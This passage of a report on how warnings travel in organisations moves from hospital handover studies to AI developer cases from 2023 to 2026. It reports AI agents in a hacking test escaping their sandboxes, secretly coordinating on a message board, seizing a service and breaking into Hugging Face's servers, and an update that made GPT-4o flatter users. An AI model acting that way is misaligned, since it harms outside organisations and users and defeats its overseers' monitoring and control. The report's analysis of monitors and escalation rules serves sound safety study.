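| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | "Team lead to find the missing logs by Thursday" |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong and what to do then | "If there is a fourth odd run, tell the advisory group that day" |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points | The team lead repeats the note, and the tester corrects it |

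Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, tested I-PASS at nine children's hospital programmes in the United States and Canada. Each programme measured errors for six months, introduced I-PASS over the next six, then measured errors for another six months at the same time of year as the first period. Nurses searched the records of 10,740 admissions for possible errors. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

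Medical errors fell by 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions. Errors that harmed a patient fell by 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers still took about two and a half minutes per patient.

The study had no control group, so something else could have improved care during those months. However, the hospitals started in three waves, which makes a coincidence less likely. Unpreventable harm also hardly changed, as expected if better handovers caused the improvement.

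Results varied widely between the nine hospitals. Errors fell significantly at six, but at one they rose from 22.1 to 26.0 per 100 admissions, possibly by chance. One hospital, which had one of the highest rates, went from 54.0 to 29.8, and without it the overall fall would have been 17%. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, so better handovers did not reliably lead to fewer errors.

Diagnostic errors fell by about a third, while medication errors, the largest group, barely changed. This pattern is promising for weak signals, since staff in a hurried handover might fail to pass on a doubt about what is wrong with a patient. But errors in taking a patient's history or examining them fell from 43 to zero, which seems implausible and may reflect a change in how people classified errors.

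This study can't show which part of I-PASS worked, because the hospitals introduced the five-part format together with a two-hour workshop, role-play, a computer course, posters, and feedback from senior doctors who watched handovers. The receiver's summary might have been crucial, or the junior doctors might have taken more care because a senior doctor was watching.

### Later tests of I-PASS

In *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) followed 32 hospitals, including some that treated adults. The share of handovers in which the receiver gave a very good or excellent summary rose from 31% to 83%. The harm that junior doctors attributed to bad handovers fell by 47%.

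The 47% figure is weaker evidence than the 23% figure from 2014. It comes from surveys answered by 59% of the doctors, who knew that their hospital had just introduced a method meant to reduce such harm. The hospitals had also applied to take part. Several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training, although they designed the study before the company existed and had separate statisticians analyse the data.

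A randomised trial in six children's intensive care units in Argentina was less encouraging. The units switched to I-PASS at different times, so researchers could compare those that had switched with those that had not. According to the Chinese health site cn-healthcare (2021), staff followed the format much more closely, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without I-PASS. The margin of error runs from a 26% fall to a 34% rise, so I-PASS may have helped somewhat, but a 30% fall like the one in 2014 is just outside that range.

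Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022), in *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, also found that handovers were still better 18 months after the intervention, but readmissions had not changed significantly. It is easier to make handovers complete than to improve patients' health, partly because many other things affect recovery.

Staff may also stop using the method. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff* calls this the most evident limitation of I-PASS, and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic template raised compliance from 73% to 96% and halved communication errors. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) summarises research in which people using structured handovers passed on more information but still left things out.

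### SBAR, and making it safer to speak up

Many hospitals use a simpler format called SBAR, which stands for situation, background, assessment and recommendation. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, reviewed the evidence on structured handovers and concluded that I-PASS "probably" improves results for patients and that SBAR "may" do so. It found no multi-site evidence for any other format, and most of the data came from teaching hospitals.

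The agency rated how certain the evidence was for each format, not how well each format works. Its ratings therefore don't show that handovers work better when the receiver repeats the message, a step SBAR lacks. SBAR also asks for a recommendation, which could discourage a tester who has an unexplained result and may have none to give.

No format helps if the tester says nothing. Psychological safety is the feeling that one can raise a problem or admit a mistake without suffering for it. *Building Psychological Safety*, a guide for managers from Businessballs, traces Edmondson's interest in it to her puzzling result about hospital errors. *Fostering Psychological Safety in Teams* (Castro, Englmaier and Guadalupe, 2022) reports a randomised trial of a way to increase it at a global healthcare company. The trial covered more than 1,000 teams and 7,000 employees, according to an early draft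 of the paper.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Proven Tactics for Improving Teams' Psychological Safety* describes a study in which Castro and colleagues encouraged managers to hold regular one-to-one meetings. In one group, employees used the meetings to say what was important to them and where they needed support. In another, the meetings focused on tasks. The researchers found that the meetings about employees' needs increased psychological safety.

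This is better evidence than a survey, because the researchers chose which managers got which instructions. The instructions are also cheap, and any company could copy them. However, an employee who feels safer with a manager will not necessarily report an odd result to another team. If the manager is the one who decides that such results are not worth passing on, the manager may hear about more of them without any more reaching other teams.

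### Features that preserve a signal

Five features recur where signals survive. The table separates the features researchers have tested individually from those they have tested only as part of a package or have only observed.

| Feature | Tested on its own | In a package, or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evidence attached | Yes. Jagiello and Hills gave people the original articles, and Sun and colleagues gave AI agents the original description of an obstacle | ASRS analysts read the reporter's own words |
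| Uncertainty stated | Partly. Budescu and colleagues tested numbers beside probability words, and van der Bles and colleagues tested the effect on trust | I-PASS includes what could go wrong |
| Receiver's understanding checked | No | I-PASS; landing crews on aircraft carriers |
| Named owner | No | In I-PASS, the incoming doctor takes over the patient and the list of tasks |
| Answer to the sender | No | ASRS analysts phone some reporters, and the newsletter shows everyone what came of the reports |

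Attaching the original has the strongest evidence, although that evidence comes from small laboratory studies and from language models. But attaching it can conflict with confidentiality. ASRS destroys reports to protect the people who wrote them, and at an AI company a set of logs may show who ran the test. A company could keep the logs open to every team, protect the tester from retaliation, and reserve anonymous reports for complaints about people.

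Only indirect evidence supports checking the receiver's understanding, but a simple calculation suggests that it could preserve many more details. If 80% of the details survive each handover, as in the later stages of the triclosan chains, and senders who hear their message repeated catch four out of five losses, then 96% would survive each handover. After four handovers, 85% would survive, compared with 41% without the check. The four-out-of-five rate is a guess, but 66% would survive four handovers even if senders caught only half of the losses.

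Replying to the sender is the least tested feature. It may also be the easiest to neglect, because nobody above the sender notices when a reply is missing. If Leon Ray had received a short reply to his memos about Challenger's joints, he would have known whether anyone had understood him, and could have corrected them if not.

### Hazards that have no category

Shift handovers suit a method like I-PASS because doctors do them every day, share much of their training, and often find out within hours if they missed something. Starmer and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would work for more complex handovers, even within medicine. At an AI company, the tester and the executive may share little training, and a launch review may happen only every few months.

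They may also be discussing something nobody has seen before. A team lead could repeat "3 odd runs in 400, cause unknown" perfectly without grasping that the cause might be serious. The tester could check understanding better by asking the lead what the result could mean for the launch and what would change their mind. Wrong answers would show the tester what the lead had not understood from the note.

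Much of the trouble in hospitals arose because staff decided whether something counted as harm before they reported it. ASRS accepts reports of anything someone thinks worth reporting, and its analysts categorise them afterwards. Between 2014 and 2023, it issued 1,556 alerts, of which 214 (about one in seven) fell under "Other". If pilots had needed to pick a recognised hazard before reporting, some of those warnings might never have arrived. An AI company's reporting form could likewise include a box for "I can't explain this", so that whoever reads the report does the sorting.

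An open box works only if someone keeps checking its contents. Macrae recommends that healthcare organisations amplify "fleeting signs of ignorance", meaning moments when people realise they don't understand something. He also wants them to keep an up-to-date list of the specific failures they fear. The list would help a reader recognise that three odd runs resemble one of those failures, and the open box would catch whatever is not yet on the list.

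Several industries have copied ASRS, including American railways, whose system NASA also runs. A similar system for AI developers could prevent a repeat of what happened before TWA Flight 514, when the warning stayed inside one airline. It would need an operator that neither regulates the companies nor competes with them, and it would be separate from the incident reports that some laws now require. Confidentiality would be harder to protect than in aviation, where thousands of pilots fly similar routes. A description of how an unreleased model misbehaved could reveal which company built it, and perhaps how to misuse it.

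Researchers inside a company could test the features in the table one at a time, which the hospitals did not do. They could randomly choose which test results the receiver has to repeat back, then ask the last person in each chain whether the cause was known and whether any data were missing. If repeating results back raised the share of correct answers from 60% to 80%, the researchers would probably need about 160 handovers to detect the increase, or somewhat more if the same few people handled most of them.

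## Cases from AI developers, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, AI developers and journalists have published enough about several incidents for outsiders to trace a warning from the person who noticed something to the person who decided how to respond. At the robotaxi company Cruise, more than 100 employees knew a fact that the company did not make clear to regulators. In two cases at OpenAI, people who could act on warnings received them but judged them too weak. In the most serious case, OpenAI's staff noticed parts of the same problem three times in about six weeks, and days later the company's models broke into another company's servers.

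### Cruise: a fact that stayed inside the company

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) as it tried to pull over.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what its staff had known and whom they had told. The firm reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after it happened. The company kept giving journalists a statement that left it out. In meetings with officials, staff played a video that showed the dragging but did not mention it, because they expected officials to see it in the video. Problems with the internet connection may have kept some officials from seeing that part.

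Nobody at Cruise doubted what had happened, so this was not a weak signal. So many people knew that each could easily assume somebody else had told the regulators. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that employees had set out to deceive officials, and blamed poor leadership and coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. However, Cruise paid for that investigation, and in November 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the accident.

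The video also shows a limit of attaching the original evidence, the remedy best supported by the experiments. Cruise showed officials the video without telling them where to look. A tester makes the same mistake by sending an executive the logs of 400 runs without mentioning that three of them went wrong.

### GPT-4o: good test results against a bad feeling

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

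OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what the company knew before the launch. Its automated tests generally looked good. It had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and those users seemed to like it. But some expert testers, who talk to each new model to get a feel for it, had said the new model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

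The company had to decide whether a few people's impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It launched the update and later described that decision as "the wrong call". As at Barings, the warning had reached the people making the decision.

In a meeting like this, a measured result has advantages over an unmeasured worry. It comes with a size and a comparison, while the testers could not say how far off the model was or what was wrong with it. They had not named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. Roger Boisjoly similarly could not quantify his concern about the seals the night before Challenger's launch. An executive who approves a launch that goes badly can also point to the good results, while one who delays a launch because of a feeling may never be able to show that the delay was worthwhile.

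However, the good results gave little information about the actual fault, sycophancy. OpenAI's launch process had no test for it, and the A/B test measured whether users liked the model, which flattery tends to make more likely.

Suppose a reviewer starts with a 10% estimate that an update is badly sycophantic. If testers report that something feels off in 60% of sycophantic updates but only 20% of sound ones, such a report triples the odds and raises the probability to 25%. The update then does well in an A/B test. If 80% of sycophantic updates and 60% of sound ones do well in such tests, this result should raise the probability further, to 31%. A reviewer with the same evidence who hasn't asked what the A/B test measures, and so treats the result as reassuring and halves the odds, ends up at 14%.

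Other staff at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance on the model, but this work had not become part of the launch process. OpenAI also suspects that the sycophancy came from a combination of changes to the model that had each looked beneficial on their own.

OpenAI promised to block future launches over qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. That promise will be hard to keep if testers also feel that many sound updates are slightly off. The company could check whether they do by having each tester record an impression before every launch, then reviewing months later which impressions proved right. Executives would then know how often a particular tester's concerns had been justified.

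### Tumbler Ridge: below the threshold

In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* (2026), authorities later learned that she had also killed her mother and half-brother at home. About two dozen other people were injured.

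In June 2025, eight months before a shooting in Canada, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the suspect's ChatGPT account. Over several days, she had described scenarios involving gun violence, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Her messages alarmed some employees, and about a dozen discussed whether to act. Fortune (2026), citing the Journal, reports that they decided not to alert the authorities.

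In a letter to a Canadian minister, OpenAI said that human reviewers had considered both whether the user had broken its rules and whether to refer her to the police. It banned the account but did not contact the police because it had found no "credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold for referral.

On this account, software detected the signal, people read it, and colleagues who disagreed about what it meant discussed it. The signal was not lost along the way, but it did not meet the threshold, because an ambiguous sign of future violence is neither clearly credible nor imminent.

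OpenAI has defended a high threshold for reporting users to the police on grounds of privacy. Reporting too readily would expose people who were writing fiction or venting anger, and an unnecessary visit from armed officers can itself do harm.

An example with invented numbers shows how hard it is to choose when to report an account to the police. Suppose reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year that describe gun violence, and five belong to people who will attack someone. Under a loose rule, the company reports four of the five and 2% of the others, so the police receive about 204 reports, only four of them about future attackers. Under a strict rule, it reports one of the five and 0.1% of the others, about 11 reports in total. The strict rule spares about 190 harmless people a police inquiry but misses three more attackers.

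No calculation can determine how many inquiries are justified to prevent one attack, and it is not clear that a company should decide this alone. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, has called for a national threshold. According to Fortune, he called a later apology by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, necessary but "grossly insufficient".

Teachers, students and a principal who survived the shooting give a different account of the decision. They sued OpenAI in September 2026, alleging that the company knew the suspect was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision" not to warn the authorities (The Straits Times, *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*, 2026). Bond (2026), of the American broadcaster NPR, reports a further allegation that staff recommended telling the police and that the company's global affairs team, led by the political strategist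 Chris Lehane, overruled them. OpenAI denies these claims. British Columbia sued the company later that month for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

The remedy depends on which account is correct. If OpenAI is right, its reviewers applied a threshold that may have been too high, and the company or a government could lower it. If the survivors are right, a lower threshold might not have helped, because a team concerned with the company's reputation could still have overruled the reviewers. The reviewers' original recommendation would be the best evidence of who is right, if the lawsuits reveal it.

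### Hugging Face: three chances to stop

Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated computers meant to keep them off the internet and out of the company's other systems. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so the test would show the models' full ability.

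The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Most of them ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI, which published a technical report on the incident on 26 August, said the agents were trying to solve the test and that no human had told them to attack anyone.

Before the break-in, the agents had begun leaving notes for one another in a shared software service, which OpenAI calls a message board. Most of these agents were supposed to work alone, so the board was an early sign that they were not staying within their limits. The table shows when people at OpenAI came across the board or related signs.

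| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and on-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
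| 5 July | The shared service had failed the night before, and responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They shut it down, closed the known flaws and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | | They resumed the tests |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
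| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual activity inside OpenAI | They stopped the tests and on 20 July connected the activity to Hugging Face |

The late May observation was probably the weakest of the three early signs, but it showed that agents were communicating and reaching the internet, the two facts that mattered most later. In its account of that week, OpenAI doesn't identify the team or say whom the team told. On 26 May, agents also used other people's access keys to create files on Hugging Face's website. OpenAI has no evidence that this is connected to the July break-in, but it was a near miss involving the same company.

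The alert on 27 June worked as intended, and the responders correctly identified agents in the test as the source of the network scanning. OpenAI does not say why the on-call staff let the test continue. Because ExploitGym is a hacking test, they may have concluded that the agents were doing what it asked of them. But that would not explain why agents in an isolated sandbox were able to scan the network.

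By 5 July the signal was no longer weak, because agents had taken over a service that many research projects used. The leaders in charge of the response treated this as a break-in through a software flaw. Their staff repaired the flaw, and OpenAI reported it to the software's maker on 6 July. But the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although OpenAI's responders had traced activity to the board eight days earlier.

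Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board. By 8 July, the day after the tests resumed, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new board. The rebuild had closed one route to the internet but had not changed the models' tendency to look for others. Some of these agents ran on a model that was trained while the first board and the internet access were available. Anyone who knew in July what the team had seen in May would have had good reason to ask, before running the model again, what it had learned from that training.

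### Why the pieces stayed apart

Each observation has an innocent explanation on its own. An agent leaving a note in a shared folder is odd but not obviously harmful, scanning is normal in a hacking test, and software often has flaws. Together, the observations describe agents that cooperate, keep getting out and gain more control each time. As in the invented example of three teams with one weak finding each, somebody had to see all the observations to recognise the pattern, and structural secrecy appears to have prevented that.

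OpenAI gave a similar explanation, writing that the behaviour of agents does not always fit "neatly within traditional safety or security incident categories". The July response needed the expertise of both security engineers, who look for the flaw that let an intruder in, and alignment researchers, who look at what the model was trying to do. OpenAI's responders classed the takeover as a security incident, so they repaired the software without looking into the model. The category narrowed their search, as it had with the stalling cars at General Motors.

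OpenAI's shorter account of the incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), partly blames the company's monitoring. OpenAI had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run it on the hacking tests. The company estimates that the current version of the software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems.

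This is plausible, because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. One described the attack as potentially outside its "intended scope" and carried on. But OpenAI improved its monitoring knowing about this incident, so the estimate may be too optimistic for the next one. An earlier alert would also have helped only if OpenAI had responded better than it did to the 27 June alert, which gave it two weeks' notice. OpenAI has since begun writing an escalation protocol for misbehaving models.

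The discovery was partly luck, and might have taken longer if agents had not also attacked OpenAI's own systems. Those attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, but they set off the alert on 19 July. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was asking about its own data and did not suspect its own models. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened.

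### What employees had already told executives

Months before the break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (The New York Times, 2026) describes the exchange, based on messages the newspaper's reporters saw.

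The reporters saw the emails themselves, so this part of the story is better supported than most accounts from unnamed employees. The claim that the company took no extra security measures afterwards comes only from the two employees. A longer summary on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *OpenAI员工早前警告AI模型失控被无视，模型突破测试环境攻击Hugging Face等机构* (2026), includes the company's reply. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI takes all security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. He added that the company had slowed some of its development work, and he acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

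The emails described a gap that turned out to matter, since OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover the hacking tests. But the warning was general. Employees at a large company probably send executives many messages about things that need more attention, and one about poor monitoring would look prophetic after almost any undetected incident. Executives could still have acted on it, without predicting an attack on Hugging Face, by asking for a list of unmonitored tests.

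OpenAI also showed the disregard for outsiders' complaints that Turner described. According to 凤凰网, the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI in July that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI's chief information security officer belittled the researchers for going to such lengths, although he later apologised and the company paid them $6,500. In September, another researcher's report of a serious flaw made no progress through the official channel until he contacted the security chief and friends who worked at OpenAI.

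Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022, as AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports. Some came away thinking that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. These employees were mostly worried about spies and thieves, not the company's own models, so their warnings did not predict the July incident. A spokeswoman replied that OpenAI invests heavily in security. One source said that in August an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work.

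The people in these reports had spoken up, some of them repeatedly and to senior managers. An employee who had seen them achieve nothing might reasonably have kept quiet about an agent leaving notes, even if they weren't afraid of anyone.

### "Should have" and "could have"

OpenAI published its full technical report and the shorter account on the same day. OpenAI wrote in the shorter account that with hindsight some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The full report has the same sentence with "could" instead of "should".

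"Could have" means only that an earlier response was possible, while "should have" is an admission that somebody made a mistake. In the summary, the company also admits weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings. Unusually, the summary was franker than the report. The reason is unclear, but the two may simply have had different authors or lawyers. Forlini and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) both quoted the weaker wording, "could have".

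Outsiders can do little to check either version. According to Forlini, OpenAI asked two independent research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse only the events of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period begins on the day the tests resumed and leaves out the late May observation, the 27 June alert and the 5 July response, so the public account of all three comes from OpenAI.

The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised the same limit in a letter to OpenAI and suggested that the agents' operation was broader than the company had acknowledged. METR was more positive. It thanked the company for sharing about 1,300 records of what the agents did and thought, and called this an excellent precedent. The access does seem to have been generous for studying how the agents behaved, which was the question the two groups had to answer. A review of how warnings moved between people would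 need staff messages from May and June and interviews with the on-call team.

### Three dismissals in October

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact.

The two sides disagree about the reason for the dismissals. OpenAI said that the researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). Balesni believes the company dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak said the company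 told him the reason was how he communicated with METR. The article also reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. The company alleged a pattern of misconduct but gave no details.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press or going beyond their jobs. Wang had opened a sensitive email in an executive's account. According to the letter, she had been given access to the account for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove that access, and she reported the mistake within minutes. The letter describes the policies for working with outside investigators as still "being developed in real time".

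Outsiders can't tell who is right without the company's evidence, but the effect on other employees doesn't depend entirely on who is right. Milliken's interviews showed that employees can learn to keep quiet by watching what happens to others. If colleagues can't tell which action broke the rule, they may avoid many kinds of contact with outsiders, including kinds the company wants. OpenAI could reduce this effect by stating the rule more precisely, even if privacy prevents it from discussing the three people.

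The three researchers write that their former colleagues are now "afraid to speak". This is their impression, not a survey result, and they are hardly neutral. More surprisingly, they write that before October staff could disagree openly and were encouraged to consult outside experts, and that 394 employees had signed a petition on the pace of AI development. If that is accurate, fear was probably not the main reason the signs in May and June went no further.

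### GPT-6.1 Astra: a warning that stopped a launch

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. 凤凰网 attributes the decision to safety concerns that researchers had raised. According to Reuters, the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests.

As with GPT-4o, staff had doubts about GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before a launch, but this time the doubts came with test results and a standard to compare them with. The results were bad, so nobody had to argue that a feeling should outweigh good numbers. OpenAI had said after the GPT-4o episode that it would treat a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra.

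The circumstances were unusual, though. OpenAI was under investigation, its models had been in the news for two months, and a week earlier it had disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model off the internet. A review had then found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had detected. Executives who approved a doubtful model then would clearly have risked their own reputations. The decision shows that a warning can stop a major launch at OpenAI, but not that it would do so when the company was under less scrutiny, or that a doubt would have been enough without a failed test.

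### Other developers

Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing. 凤凰网 also names Google, and reports that in these incidents models escaped their test environments and attacked other systems without the companies' knowledge. That suggests a failure of detection. Neither article mentions an employee who had seen an earlier sign, so these incidents can't yet be compared with OpenAI's on how well staff passed on warnings.

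OpenAI appears most often in this history partly because it has published so much. Without its own reports, nobody outside the company would know about the team in late May, the advice on 27 June or the testers who thought GPT-4o felt off. Like a hospital ward that reports more of its errors, a company that publishes more can look more dangerous than one that publishes less.

Publication is probably only part of the explanation. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI has the most known cases of worrying behaviour, with about a dozen in which its systems broke into other organisations or tried to, and experts consider some of them the most disturbing. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee who now criticises the company, blames poor security and careless training, but adds that other developers are not much better. A higher count of known cases could mean that a company has more incidents, or that it finds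 or discloses more of them.

Anthropic, Meta and Google could make a comparison possible by also publishing, for each incident, the date an employee first saw a related sign and whom that employee told.

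## Escalation rules at AI developers, and the laws behind them

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI set out new rules for when its staff must pass on a warning or stop a test. Other developers have published their own rules, and lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have made some of them compulsory. Most of the evidence comes from these documents, so it is much easier to find out what a company has promised than what its staff do.

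### OpenAI's plan of August 2026

Escalation means sending a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. In its technical report on the break-in, OpenAI said it would add a protocol for misbehaving models to its existing plan for safety incidents. The table shows which kind of loss each rule could prevent.

| Rule | Loss it guards against | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation triggers: conditions, written in advance and graded by severity, that oblige staff to escalate | One person decides that a sign isn't worth passing on | In development |
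| A list of teams that must join the response | Security staff repair a flaw and nobody asks what the model was trying to do | Promised |
| Decision rights: recognised authority to pause a test, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart | Everyone assumes that somebody else will decide | Promised |
| Automatic alerts to security and research staff | The sign reaches one team, or reaches people too late | In use, with a goal of 30 minutes |
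| A pause unless staff can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false | People treat an ambiguous sign as harmless | Expected of staff |

At OpenAI, software that reads the models' written reasoning should alert staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page someone at any hour. The people paged may end the experiment at once. If they can't conclusively establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A test could run for about an hour after the software finds a problem. OpenAI is working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

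### The burden of proof

On 27 June, OpenAI's on-call staff had an alert they could partly explain and let the test continue. Under the new rule, doubt is a reason to stop, so whoever wants to continue has to show that it is safe. The night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers instead had to prove that the shuttle was not ready.

In an invented example, a company gets 200 serious alerts a year, of which four are real. Within 30 minutes, staff can prove that 150 of the 196 false alarms are false, and they recognise one of the real problems. That leaves 49 unresolved alerts, 46 of them false and three real. If staff stop a test only when they are sure of a problem, they stop one test and let three real problems continue. If they also pause tests whenever they are unsure, they catch all four problems but pause 46 harmless tests, or about 15 for each extra problem caught. At six hours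 a pause, the company loses 276 hours of harmless testing a year.

A pause costs little if a test can resume where it left off, and more if it stops a training run that occupies thousands of expensive chips. Either way, it costs far less than a cancelled launch, so this is one of the few places where a company can justify acting on a weak signal.

The rule could become less effective in practice, though, because as the half hour runs out, staff who know that a pause will annoy their colleagues have a reason to judge the alert false. If they cleared 20 of the 49 unresolved alerts on weak evidence, they would on average clear one of the real problems too. The company could discourage this by having someone else recheck a sample of cleared alerts.

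Staff also have to agree on what a false alert is. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the network scanning to a hacking test. Staff could disagree about whether that was a false alarm, because there was no intruder but agents that should have been isolated were working together. OpenAI is developing triggers that would help, including attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. Responders would then have to ask whether the behaviour had happened, whatever the explanation for it.

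### From the pager to the board

Staff who are paged can pause a test without asking a superior, much as any sailor on an aircraft carrier can stop flight operations. Deciding when to restart may be harder. In July, OpenAI resumed its tests two days after it discovered that agents had taken over the shared service, once staff had repaired the flaws they knew about. If a restart requires only a repair, people with doubts must again prove that testing is unsafe. OpenAI intends to clarify who has the right to make certain decisions, including restarts.

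Larger decisions follow the slower route described earlier, through the Safety Advisory Group and the company's leadership, with oversight by the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI does not specify in its incident response plan how severe a signal must be to reach the advisory group or the committee. An alert that a responder clears may therefore reach the advisory group only as part of a monthly total, if at all. The original alert, with the responder's reason for clearing it, would be more useful.

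OpenAI has acted on a threshold at least once. According to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026), the company said on 7 August that it had paused parts of its Astra model's development after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and hacking. The newsletter reports that the model had crossed the "critical" cybersecurity threshold. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards for a model at that level even during development.

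Such rules are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve developers and finds conditions for halting deployment in nine of them and for halting development in eight. Most of these conditions concern capabilities, which companies test on a schedule and score. The rules protect a signal well once it is a test result, but a tester who finds three odd runs with no known cause has no score to compare with a threshold.

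### Anthropic's risk reports and Google DeepMind's thresholds

Anthropic relies more on written argument. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that the company can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a risk threshold. It therefore publishes risk reports in which it argues that the risks are acceptable. An argument can cover a hazard that no test measures, but someone has to judge its quality, and Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree about what counts as a good assessment.

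The trial version, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), shows one way to publish disagreement alongside a conclusion. Four people signed the report, and two other employees, Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger, wrote an internal review, which Anthropic published with the report and a review by METR. Readers could see who had made the argument and where colleagues found it weak. Naming reviewers also gives them a reason to be careful, although it could make a junior employee more cautious about criticising the company.

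Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report also includes a review of the risk assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. A model can check a long argument for gaps with little effort and has no need to please a manager. But if the models were hiding something, this review would be the least trustworthy part of the report.

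Anthropic did disclose some failures in the report. Those listed in Mowshowitz's commentary on it, *Anthropic Risk Report*, include agents that ran unmonitored with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, can act as a check on executives. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that both must approve a risk report when the decision to proceed rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger the company adds to what its competitors already create. In April 2026, Anthropic also formalised regular briefings for the trust and gave it the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. The trustees can therefore request an outside review if they suspect that a summary leaves something out. Challenger's launch director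 could not do this because he had no reason to suspect anything.

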